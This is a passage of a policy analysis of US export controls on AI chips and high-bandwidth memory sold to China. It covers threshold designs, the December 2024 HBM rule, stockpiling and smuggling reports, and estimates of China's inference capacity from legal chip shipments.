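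Capacity makes more sense as a supplement to bandwidth. The 141-gigabyte H20 leaves almost three times as much room for caches beside a 70-billion-parameter model as the 96-gigabyte version. A rule that ignores capacity would not count that increase.

### Ratios and weighted sums

The H20 stands out most clearly in the ratio of bandwidth to compute. It has 1.7 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each point of TPP, compared with 0.5 for the 950DT, 0.3 for the H200 and about 0.14 for the B300. A limit of 1 would catch the H20 and no other chip in the table.

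But the ratio of bandwidth to TPP is a poor guide to how useful a chip is, because it measures only the balance between the two. The most powerful chip in the table has the lowest ratio, while Nvidia's P100, released in 2016 with 732 gigabytes per second and a TPP of about 340, would score 2.2 and need a licence. A manufacturer could also comply by adding compute, which regulators don't want to encourage. The compute limits would stop it from adding much, and together the two rules would work like a bandwidth limit that rises with TPP. A laboratory would have to verify both figures, and an error in either could change the result.

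A weighted sum avoids some of these problems. Suppose BIS scored each chip against the H100 and gave compute and bandwidth equal weight:

score = ½ × (TPP ÷ 15,832) + ½ × (bandwidth ÷ 3,350)

The H100 scores 1 and the H20 scores 0.67. The sum treats a shortage of compute as something that extra bandwidth can make good, but a single chip has to do both kinds of work, and the times add up. If a job takes the H100 half its time in compute-limited work and half in memory-limited work, the speed of another chip on the same job is

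speed = 1 ÷ [½ ÷ (TPP ÷ 15,832) + ½ ÷ (bandwidth ÷ 3,350)]

The table gives both results. Both treat TPP as a measure of usable compute, which flatters the B300 because of its 4-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Weighted sum | Speed on a half-and-half job |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2.9–3.1 | 2.8–2.9 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Nvidia H100, H800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.88 | 0.87 |
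| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The two formulas give nearly the same result for balanced chips, but their results for the H20 differ by a factor of 2.5. In tests of decoding DeepSeek's models, the H20 reached 24 to 36 percent of the output of an H100 or H800, which is closer to the lower figure. This is partly luck, since nobody chose the weights to fit those tests. The higher figure makes more sense for a company that already owns H800s and can give its H20s only the work that suits them. A regulator would have to decide which kind of buyer to plan for.

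Whatever the weights, a weighted sum also lets chip designers trade compute for bandwidth. With a limit of 1 on the sum, a chip with the H20's compute could have 6.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, more than the H200 has. The speed formula is even less restrictive, because a chip with the H20's compute would never score above 0.3, however much bandwidth it had. BIS would need a separate cap on bandwidth in either case, and the score would then be more complex than a simple "or" rule with little added benefit.

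The combined limit in the April letters is a weighted sum that gives DRAM and interconnect bandwidth equal weight. It works better than a sum of compute and bandwidth would, because both terms have the same unit and a designer can partly substitute one for the other by moving memory to the other end of an interconnect link.

### Measured tokens per second

BIS could skip the specifications and measure how fast a chip runs a language model. This would account for every kind of memory and catch unusual designs that no definition covers. It would also bring the rule closest to its purpose, if that purpose is to limit inference.

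A chip's measured performance depends heavily on the test. In SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, the H200's lead over the H100 ranged from 9 percent to 13-fold, depending on the model. The H20 would look weak if BIS tested only DeepSeek's models, but better than the H100 if BIS tested a dense model with a single user.

Manufacturers could cheat because they write much of the software. A company that wanted a low score could submit its chip with unfinished software, like AMD's first version for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and improve it after the sale. The laboratory would need to write its own optimised programs for every chip or wait months for good ones to appear. Some harmless products would also score high, since a good gaming card runs small models very quickly.

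Measured speed would be more useful for flagging chips for review than as a legal limit. BIS could run several models at different batch sizes on chips that fall below the thresholds, and look more closely at any that perform far better than expected from their TPP. These tests would have flagged the H20 on a dense model at low batch sizes.

### Chips that run models from SRAM

The January test counts only DRAM when measuring memory bandwidth, so it leaves out chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM on the processor. By the company's commonly quoted figures, Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second, and it has no external DRAM. Its total DRAM bandwidth under the January test is therefore zero, although it can read its memory ten times as fast as a B300.

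Groq's chip is still subject to the compute limits. Groq advertises 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000, so the chip falls under 3A090.a and needs a licence for export to China. A cut-down version might not need one, because the die is about 725 square millimetres and the 2023 thresholds allow a TPP of just under 2,320 for that area. Groq could remove about 60 percent of the compute, keep all the SRAM and stay outside the compute thresholds and any limit on DRAM. Cerebras's wafer-sized processors have so much compute that cutting them to fit the thresholds would leave little of the product.

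This gap is less serious than it appears from the bandwidth figure. The original Groq chip does only about 9 operations for each byte it reads, so with a dense model it becomes compute-limited at a batch size of 5, and the cut-down version would become compute-limited at a batch size of 2. A compute limit therefore constrains this kind of chip much more than it constrained the H20.

The small memory capacity of each Groq chip is another obstacle. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about 300 chips to hold its weights, and the cache for each user with a 4,000-token context fills the memory of nearly 6 more. The design suits companies that will pay for very fast answers, and a buyer has to order so many chips that an exporter would almost certainly notice.

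Nvidia licensed Groq's SRAM chip designs in December 2025, and its accounts for the first half of fiscal year 2027 include a payment related to Groq. If Nvidia builds SRAM chips in volume, a Chinese version would be a predictable next step.

BIS cannot close the gap just by counting SRAM bandwidth, because every modern processor has extremely fast caches. A limit on SRAM capacity alone would also cover too many chips. AMD's EPYC 9684X, a server processor for engineering simulations, has more than 1,100 megabytes of cache. But few products have both large SRAM and high compute. A rule for chips with at least 200 megabytes of SRAM and a TPP of at least 1,600 would cover the cut-down Groq design but not the EPYC. BIS would need to review these limits regularly, because caches on ordinary AI chips are growing.

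### Limits that age at different speeds

A fixed threshold becomes stricter over time relative to the best chips on the market. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit compute doubles every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth about every 3.3 years. At those rates, compute grows 4.3-fold in three years and bandwidth grows 1.9-fold.

The January 2026 limits on TPP and memory bandwidth would become outdated at different rates, because compute per chip is growing faster than bandwidth. The B300 has 2.6 to 2.9 times the permitted TPP but only 1.2 times the permitted bandwidth. If both trends continued for three years after the B300, the best American chip would have 11 or 12 times the permitted TPP but only 2.3 times the permitted bandwidth. Unless BIS changed the limits, China would fall far behind in compute per chip and much less in memory bandwidth. A fixed limit on the ratio of bandwidth to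 compute would instead catch fewer new chips each year, because that ratio halves about every two and a half years.

Bandwidth can grow much faster than the average from one generation to the next, however. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied chips up to 2025. Nvidia began production shipments of the next generation, Vera Rubin, in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and it advertises 22 terabytes per second for each Rubin chip. That is 2.75 times the B300's bandwidth, an increase that would take nearly five years at the average rate but took little more than one. With that one generation, the January bandwidth limit fell from 81 percent of the best American chip's bandwidth to 30 percent.

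BIS could avoid some of this by defining the limit as a share of the best chip on sale in the United States. This would keep the American lead constant, which suits a policy of selling China chips from behind the frontier, but it would undermine a policy of denying China inference capacity because each better American chip would automatically raise the limit. Officials would also have to watch Huawei, whose Ascend 960DT is due in early 2027 with an announced bandwidth of 9,600 gigabytes per second. A limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second will then keep the chips Nvidia can sell to China below that announced figure.

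Several bills in Congress, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, would write chip parameters into law. This would protect a threshold from an administration that wants to relax it, but it would also make the threshold harder to correct when memory improves as suddenly as it did in 2026, or when a designer finds a kind of memory that the definition does not cover.

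## Controlling high-bandwidth memory as a component

In December 2024, four months before it restricted the H20, BIS added HBM itself to the control list. Chinese AI chip designers need HBM for their chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it.

### From memory dies to an AI chip

An HBM manufacturer starts with thin dies of DRAM. It etches thousands of tiny holes through each die and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry data vertically. It then stacks the dies, usually eight or twelve, on a logic die that handles traffic with the processor. A packaging plant places several finished stacks beside a processor on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. The wiring gives an HBM3 stack 1,024 data lines, compared with 32 for a GDDR7 chip.

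One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so even a small error rate per layer can ruin many stacks. If each layer of an eight-die stack has a 96 percent chance of working, about 72 percent of the stacks work. If the chance falls to 85 percent, about 27 percent do.

According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97 percent of HBM production. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50, 33 and 18 percent. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had 10 percent of total DRAM revenue but almost none of the revenue from HBM.

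Processors and HBM come from different factories, so a country can have plenty of one and still be short of AI chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would make enough processor dies in 2025 for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs. They expected Huawei, which also had dies left over from TSMC, to finish only 805,000 chips that year because it lacked HBM for the rest.

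### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the entry for AI chips as ECCN 3A090.c. A stack needs a licence if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

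For a stack inside a package, the exporter calculates bandwidth density from the bandwidth and area of the package. BIS chose density over total bandwidth because a chip maker could avoid a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. It had added performance density to the processor thresholds for much the same reason.

The memory in an H20 makes a good example. The chip has six HBM3 stacks with a combined bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, or about 667 each. A stack of that generation measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, which gives

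667 ÷ 121 = 5.5

or nearly three times the limit. The next table repeats the calculation for other kinds of memory. The stack sizes are commonly quoted figures, and BIS may have used slightly different ones. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* remarked that it did not know which areas belonged in the calculation.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Status for China |
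|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip | 112 | 168 | 0.7 | Outside 3A090.c |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Licence or exception |
| HBM2E stack, as in the Ascend 910C | 400 | 110 | 3.6 | Licence |
| HBM3 stack, as in the H20 | 667 | 121 | 5.5 | Licence |
| HBM3E stack | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 | Licence |

The limit of 2 separates HBM from ordinary memory without distinguishing between faster and slower HBM. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. The rule's text covers HBM2E and older generations, although Patel and his co-authors describe it as a control on anything more advanced than HBM2E.

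Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, but BIS claims authority over foreign-made HBM if the manufacturer relied on American technology or tools. Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China or another D:5 country, or to send it anywhere for a company headquartered in one. BIS normally refuses licences for Chinese companies and grants them for foreign companies that operate in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers only HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An American or allied company can ship such HBM to China without a licence if it sells directly to the designer of the finished product and delivers directly to the packaging plant. The finished product must stay under the 3A090 thresholds for processors. A Chinese packaging plant must send everything back to the exporter,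 who counts the stacks. If more than 1 percent are missing, the exporter must stop shipping until it has an explanation, or report the gap to BIS within 60 days.

On these figures, HBM2 qualifies for the exception and HBM2E does not. But the 910C's memory is close to the threshold and would qualify if its area were just over 121 square millimetres instead of 110.

### Loose stacks and packaged ones

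The rule does not cover HBM packaged with a processor if the package's dominant function is processing. The exporter classifies such a package as a processor, based on its TPP and performance density. BIS reasoned that the controls on finished chips were sufficient.

No such controls applied to the H20 until April 2025. From the end of 2024, Samsung could not sell Huawei any loose stacks of HBM3, but until that April Nvidia could sell most Chinese companies any number of H20s, each containing six stacks.

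Whether the exemption was a mistake depends on what BIS wanted. In its rule, BIS called HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale", which suggests that it wanted to keep fast memory out of Chinese data centres. H20 sales defeated that aim. But BIS also wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips, and selling Chinese companies working Nvidia chips does not supply them with parts for Huawei chips.

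The exemption fits quite well with the policy of selling chips that are behind the frontier. A shortage of HBM limits Huawei's output, so Chinese companies that need memory bandwidth have to buy more of it from Nvidia. AI Frontiers argues that strong HBM controls are essential to the H200 policy for this reason. Anyone who wants to limit Chinese inference would instead favour IFP's proposal to control every data centre chip packaged with restricted HBM.

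### The stockpile

BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and required companies to comply from 31 December. That month, Samsung reportedly sold seven million HBM stacks to Chinese buyers, which AI Frontiers values at over $1 billion. The government had been signalling its plans for nine months by then, and Chinese companies had been stockpiling for much of that time.

Patel and colleagues put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of which Samsung sold directly. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung. Both calculate that this was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks each, which assumes that no chips fail during packaging. If 30 percent fail, as AI Frontiers assumes elsewhere, the stacks are enough for about 1.1 million.

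SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B has four stacks, so the chips from those two years would contain roughly eight million stacks, and making them would take 11 million with the same packaging losses. Other Chinese designers also needed memory. The forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM around the end of 2025 is therefore plausible, but only if much of the stock was wasted or went to Huawei's competitors.

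A shorter gap between announcement and compliance would have reduced the stockpile. AI Frontiers recommends issuing future controls with minimal notice, even if that means somewhat less agreement with allies. Seven million stacks is more than all the 910Cs Huawei produced in 2025 contained, which supports the recommendation. But much of the buying came before the announcement, and BIS could have prevented that only by keeping its plans secret from the allies whose companies make the memory.

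### Memory recovered from other products

Smugglers also exploited the exemption for packaged memory. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025 so that buyers in China could remove it and use it elsewhere. SemiAnalysis exposed the trade and judged from the companies' revenues that it had stopped.

By late 2026 something similar was apparently happening again. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information that HBM still enters China attached to processors too weak for any data centre. Workshops then remove the HBM, and many of the stacks crack or warp in the process. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The report relied on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes, so it does not show whether this trade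 supplies enough memory for thousands of AI chips or hundreds of thousands.

BIS might be able to act against such packages under the existing text. If a processor is useless and the buyer throws it away, processing is hardly the package's dominant function. Proving that would be difficult, though, because the exporter classifies the product and an inspector would need to know what the buyer plans to do with it. BIS requires the exporter to count every stack of memory sent to a Chinese packaging plant under the licence exception, but not stacks that leave a foreign plant already attached to something.

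IFP's rule would address both this problem and the H20, because it would apply no matter how weak the processor is. But a smuggler could claim that the chip was for some other use, and BIS would have to decide how to treat the network and signal-processing chips that also use HBM.

AI Frontiers suggests less sweeping changes. It recommends that BIS warn packaging companies about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove, and that Congress pay whistleblowers out of the resulting fines. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed such payments in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025.

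### The machines that make HBM

China can also make its own HBM, so the December 2024 rule restricted some of the machines used to make it. One new entry covers machines that etch the holes for TSVs. It applies to those that remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon per minute, keep the variation in depth across a wafer to 2 percent or less, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. BIS chose these values to cover machines for high-volume production of modern stacks and exclude those for older processes. Another entry covers machines that thin the back of a wafer to expose the TSVs.

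BIS also claimed authority over foreign machines that contain a chip made using American technology. According to AI Frontiers, this covers essentially every supplier outside China. But BIS then exempted exporters in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose controls are similar, though not identical, to the American ones.

Patel and his co-authors wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading TSV-making machines from Japan. The rules restricted the best machines for bonding the layers, but CXMT could use older ones at lower speed without much extra cost. It had also stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that CXMT had enough to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, and would then have trouble expanding or moving to newer generations.

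The controls had two further gaps in early 2026. Chinese companies could still buy older Dutch lithography machines, which can print finer patterns than they were built for if the factory exposes each layer several times. The controls also did not cover machines for hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two layers directly and makes the stack thinner. Manufacturers will probably need hybrid bonding for later generations of HBM.

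CXMT was not on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a special licence to supply. AI Frontiers attributes this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45 percent of its revenue in China. BIS reportedly considered adding CXMT in 2025 and then shelved the idea during trade talks with China.

In the same talks, according to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to loosen the controls on HBM and on the equipment for making it, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. The request is consistent with the production estimates, but it does not prove that HBM was the main bottleneck, because a negotiator may ask for what seems obtainable rather than what is most valuable. Washington kept the ban on loose HBM, which was still in force in November 2026.

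### Chinese HBM in late 2026

In February 2026 CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had postponed HBM3 to the second half of the year. By October CXMT had sent samples of the next generation, HBM3E, to several Chinese chip designers.

Popa cites a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it would probably cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT still planned to start limited production by the end of December, because Chinese chip makers could not get enough memory from anyone else.

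The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT is already producing the chips in small quantities. The Standard's *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports* says that CXMT plans to expand production in 2027, and that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon are testing the memory with their processors.

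Huawei's supply is harder to explain. Huawei announced its own HBM in September 2025, and *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that it now ships this memory without naming a manufacturer, although no Chinese company makes HBM in volume. The manufacturer could be CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) repeats claims that Huawei runs DRAM factories through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker in Shenzhen. Huawei denies this.

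Huawei does not seem to have enough high-bandwidth memory for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT. Stan reports that the company has told some customers that the chip will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both manufacturers say they comply with the export rules.

The 960DT's announced specifications fit this account. Its 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth match eight standard HBM3E stacks, which provide 36 gigabytes and 1.2 terabytes per second each. Standard HBM3 runs at about 0.82 terabytes per second. If CXMT's new memory is no faster than that, eight stacks would give the 960DT about 6.6 terabytes per second, a third less than Huawei promised. Customers who rely on Chinese memory may therefore get a chip that is much slower at decode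 than those who obtain Korean memory.

Huawei is also working on a different HBM design, with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the design has 4,096 data lines per stack and five layers of silicon joined by hybrid bonding, and that Huawei will present it at a conference in February 2027.

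Doubling the lines would let Huawei match a foreign stack's bandwidth with memory that runs each line half as fast, which would help a company without access to the best DRAM. But production could be difficult because the design bonds whole wafers together, so the manufacturer cannot discard bad dies before stacking them. If 90 percent of the dies on each of five wafers work, only 59 percent of the stacks will, unless the design includes spare circuits. A conference paper is also weak evidence of when a factory could make the design in volume.

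### How many chips the memory allows

Estimates of China's HBM supply differ severalfold, and some ignore packaging losses. The next table shows how many 910Cs three of these estimates would supply at eight stacks per chip, both with no losses and with the 30 percent loss that AI Frontiers assumes.

| Supply | Stacks (millions) | 910Cs, no losses | 910Cs, 30 percent lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile (Patel and colleagues) | 13 | 1,625,000 | 1,140,000 |
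| CXMT's output in 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | 2 | 250,000 | 175,000 |
| Chinese output in 2026 (AI Frontiers) | 7 | 875,000 | 610,000 |

The two forecasts for 2026, from September 2025 and February 2026, now look too high, at least for CXMT, which had not started volume production of HBM by late November. Huawei's unnamed source may have made up some of the difference. Smuggled memory would add to the total, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of it.

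McGuire attributed to SemiAnalysis a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips in 2025, which Patel and colleagues' forecast may also explain. The September article gives a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026, after the stockpile runs out. For 2025, it gives 805,000 and rejects a reported figure of 200,000.

Patel and his co-authors estimated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every processor die, about 17 times their forecast with the control in place. This comparison exaggerates the control's effect, because five million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks of HBM, as many as five million of Nvidia's B300s would need. Without export controls, Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for that memory in a market that was already short of it. The control probably reduced Huawei's possible output in 2026 by a large share, but by less than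 the 94 percent the comparison implies.

Huawei can also stretch its HBM supply, as it does by reserving its fastest memory for the 950DT. Replacing HBM with graphics memory everywhere would be much less attractive. Patel and colleagues consider graphics memory unsuitable for training leading models with reinforcement learning or serving them at scale.

### A real bottleneck, for a limited time

Prices are the clearest sign that the control has had an effect. At $4,000 a stack, the memory for an eight-stack chip costs $32,000, nearly three times what Chinese companies pay for a whole RTX Pro 5500. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. Some of the increase came from AI companies worldwide competing for memory rather than from export controls. But a worldwide shortage does not explain why Chinese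 buyers pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels.

Export controls on HBM are harder to design around than controls on processors. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the compute thresholds while remaining good at decode. A memory maker cannot do the same with HBM, because a stack below the threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre would be much too slow to be worth making. The three main suppliers are also large companies that do far more business outside China than in it, so they have a strong reason to comply.

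The equipment controls are weaker because they depend on more companies and more governments. Japan in particular has its own laws and a large industry to protect. This weakness matters more over time because Chinese factories, rather than smugglers, could end the shortage. Patel and his co-authors calculated that China could produce tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity, once CXMT has the machines to convert ordinary DRAM lines. CXMT would also have to raise its yield, because at 25 percent it needs almost three times as many wafers per working stack as SK Hynix.

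The control gives CXMT a reason to make that investment. If Chinese designers could buy Korean HBM3E, few would want memory that costs more, performs like the previous generation and comes from a production line where most chips fail. Under the ban, CXMT has guaranteed customers while it learns. Beijing wanted a domestic memory industry long before December 2024 and would have paid for one anyway, but the ban probably made Chinese chip designers more willing to test and buy early products, which state funding cannot easily do.

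How long the bottleneck lasts therefore depends mainly on CXMT's access to equipment. If CXMT uses up its stock in 2027 and cannot replace it, the shortage could last for years. If Japanese suppliers keep selling it what it needs, or Chinese toolmakers catch up, the planned expansion of HBM3E production in 2027 could remove much of the constraint on Huawei within a year or two. In that case, US controls would have delayed Chinese accelerators considerably without stopping them, and a further ban on loose HBM would do little because Huawei would no longer need to import it.

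## Estimating China's inference capacity from legal chip shipments

To judge whether a control is working, or how much another batch of licences would add, officials need a rough idea of how much inference China can already run. No government publishes a breakdown, so analysts estimate the figure by counting chips. Legal shipments are the easiest to count because the companies that sell the chips report their revenue. The calculation has four terms:

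capacity = chips shipped × share in use × output per chip × share of time busy

An analyst does this for each chip model and year, then adds up the results. The second term removes chips that have failed or are still in a warehouse. Output per chip can be a specification, such as TPP, or a measured speed, such as tokens per second. A measured speed already reflects the gap between a chip's peak and actual performance, so the last term should then cover only the hours when a chip has no work. Otherwise the analyst counts the same loss twice.

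### How many H20s reached China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies on Epoch AI's data for most foreign chips, counts 1,495,352 H20s sold to Chinese buyers before the April 2025 licence requirement. It also counts about 320,000 A100s and A800s, 116,000 H800s and 32,500 of AMD's MI308X. The H20 figure is less exact than it looks, but revenue data support it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion. IFP valued the 1.3 million H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had on order in early 2025 at just over $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. At that price, $18 billion would buy a little under 1.5 million chips.

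IFP also wrote that roughly a million H20s were already in China. The licence requirement stopped most of the order, so adding the full order to that million, for a total of 2.3 million, gives too high a count. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, or some 370,000 chips, in the quarter to April 2025, before the requirement took effect. If IFP's million is the stock before that quarter, the total is about 1.4 million, close to ChinaTalk's count.

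Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-down is harder to convert into a number of chips. Companies value unsold stock at cost rather than sale price, and the charge also covered commitments to buy parts that Nvidia may never have assembled. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Nvidia still had more than several hundred thousand H20s to sell, including the version with more memory.

Few of those seem to have gone to China. Fortune (2025) reported that some Chinese customers had licences by August but that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July. According to VectorShift, H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, enough for 4,000 chips, because the large orders Nvidia had hoped for never came. China's H20 stock has therefore barely grown since April 2025, and it shrinks as chips fail, which ChinaTalk does not account for. If 5 percent failed each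 year, about 1.35 million would still work in late 2026.

ChinaTalk also leaves out the L20, the L2 and the gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies can buy without a licence. These could matter for inference, though the number ordered doesn't reliably indicate how many will arrive. If Nvidia delivers 5 to 10 percent of the RTX Pro 5500s that Chinese companies ordered in 2026, those cards will have as much combined memory bandwidth as 50,000 to 105,000 H20s.

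### H200s: applications, approvals and deliveries

The gap between approved and shipped chips is much wider for the H200. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies applied to ship over 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables date from 11 May and are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

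The records list buyers for 572,000 of the approved chips. Nvidia had approval to sell 75,000 each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD had approval for four sales of 75,000 chips each, two of them to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

Over 30 percent of the AI chips approved for China were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. McGuire cited this percentage to Reuters as a share of the chips "sent to China", but it is a share of approvals, not deliveries. If all 879,000 approved chips had arrived, they would have added about as much compute as a million H100s, more than twice as much as all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count.

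H200 deliveries to China started late. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs BIS, told the committee that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* described deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. By then Beijing was granting import permits case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware added that Hong Kong, where the chips were supposed to stay, lacked the electricity to run them.

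The latest figures, from November, conflict. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report, based on two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. But AsiaOne also reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, which include the H200, came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several H100 deals in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases imply a price of about $25,000 a chip before any black-market premium. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, or fewer if the H200 costs more. It would buy 600,000 only at $4,000 a chip.

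Earlier sales cannot explain the difference, because Kessler called deliveries trivial less than two weeks before that quarter began. At least 300,000 of the 879,000 approved chips were AMD's, which leaves at most 579,000 for Nvidia, fewer than the 600,000, although BIS may have approved more after May. The 600,000 may include chips that Nvidia sold to server makers and recorded as sales to another country, or chips that buyers had reserved but not paid for.

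Nvidia's reported revenue is the better evidence, since a listed company can get into serious trouble for misstating it. The best current estimate is therefore about 100,000 H200s sold under licence. Several large internet companies have about 10,000 each, so the number in use on the mainland is probably in the tens of thousands. AMD gave no delivery figure when the records came out. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s, so the total is unlikely to grow soon.

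### What an H20 is worth in H100s

Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. For the H20, this gives the same ratio as dividing its TPP by the H100's. By this measure, one million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. By memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.2 million H100s, eight times as many.

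ChinaTalk acknowledges that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference, but it still counts each H20 as 0.15 of an H100 because it has no better standard unit. The next table converts the 1.5 million H20s to H100 equivalents in several ways, using the measurements and roofline predictions from earlier sections. Some of the tests compared the H20 with the H800, which has the same compute and memory bandwidth as the H100.

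| Measure | H100s per H20 | H100 equivalents of 1.5 million H20s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 0.15 | 220,000 |
| Decode of DeepSeek's models, large batches (measured) | 0.24–0.36 | 360,000–540,000 |
| Decode of a dense 70-billion-parameter model, large batches, 4,000-token contexts (predicted) | 0.58 | 870,000 |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts, maths tasks (measured) | 0.42–0.95 | 630,000–1,400,000 |
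| Decode of a dense 70-billion-parameter model, one user (predicted) | 0.7–1.19 | 1,050,000–1,800,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 1,800,000 |

At large batch sizes, the H20s provide as much inference capacity as 360,000 to 870,000 H100s. At a batch size of one, they match 1.05 to 1.8 million H100s, with the lower figure applying if the software wastes part of the H20's arithmetic on empty rows. The first range is more realistic for a country's whole stock because most tokens come from busy services that run large batches. Long contexts on models with grouped attention would raise this estimate to as much as 1.9 million.

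Capacity can also be estimated in tokens. Suppose 1.35 million H20s still work and all of them run DeepSeek-R1 at the speeds Ant Group measured, about 2,060 prompt tokens per second per chip in prefill and 675 output tokens per second per chip in decode. If users send three tokens for every one they receive, half the chips must handle prefill, and the other half could produce about 460 million tokens per second. If the chips are in use half the time, they would produce roughly 20 trillion output tokens a day.

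That figure assumes developers use the chips only for inference, but they also need them for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. A similar split in China would leave about 10 trillion tokens a day for users.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that chips from Chinese designers amount to 904,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei accounts for 701,000, from about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine other companies, led by Alibaba's T-Head, have sold about 1.2 million chips, but most are so weak that together they add only about 200,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's 90 percent confidence range for all Chinese chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

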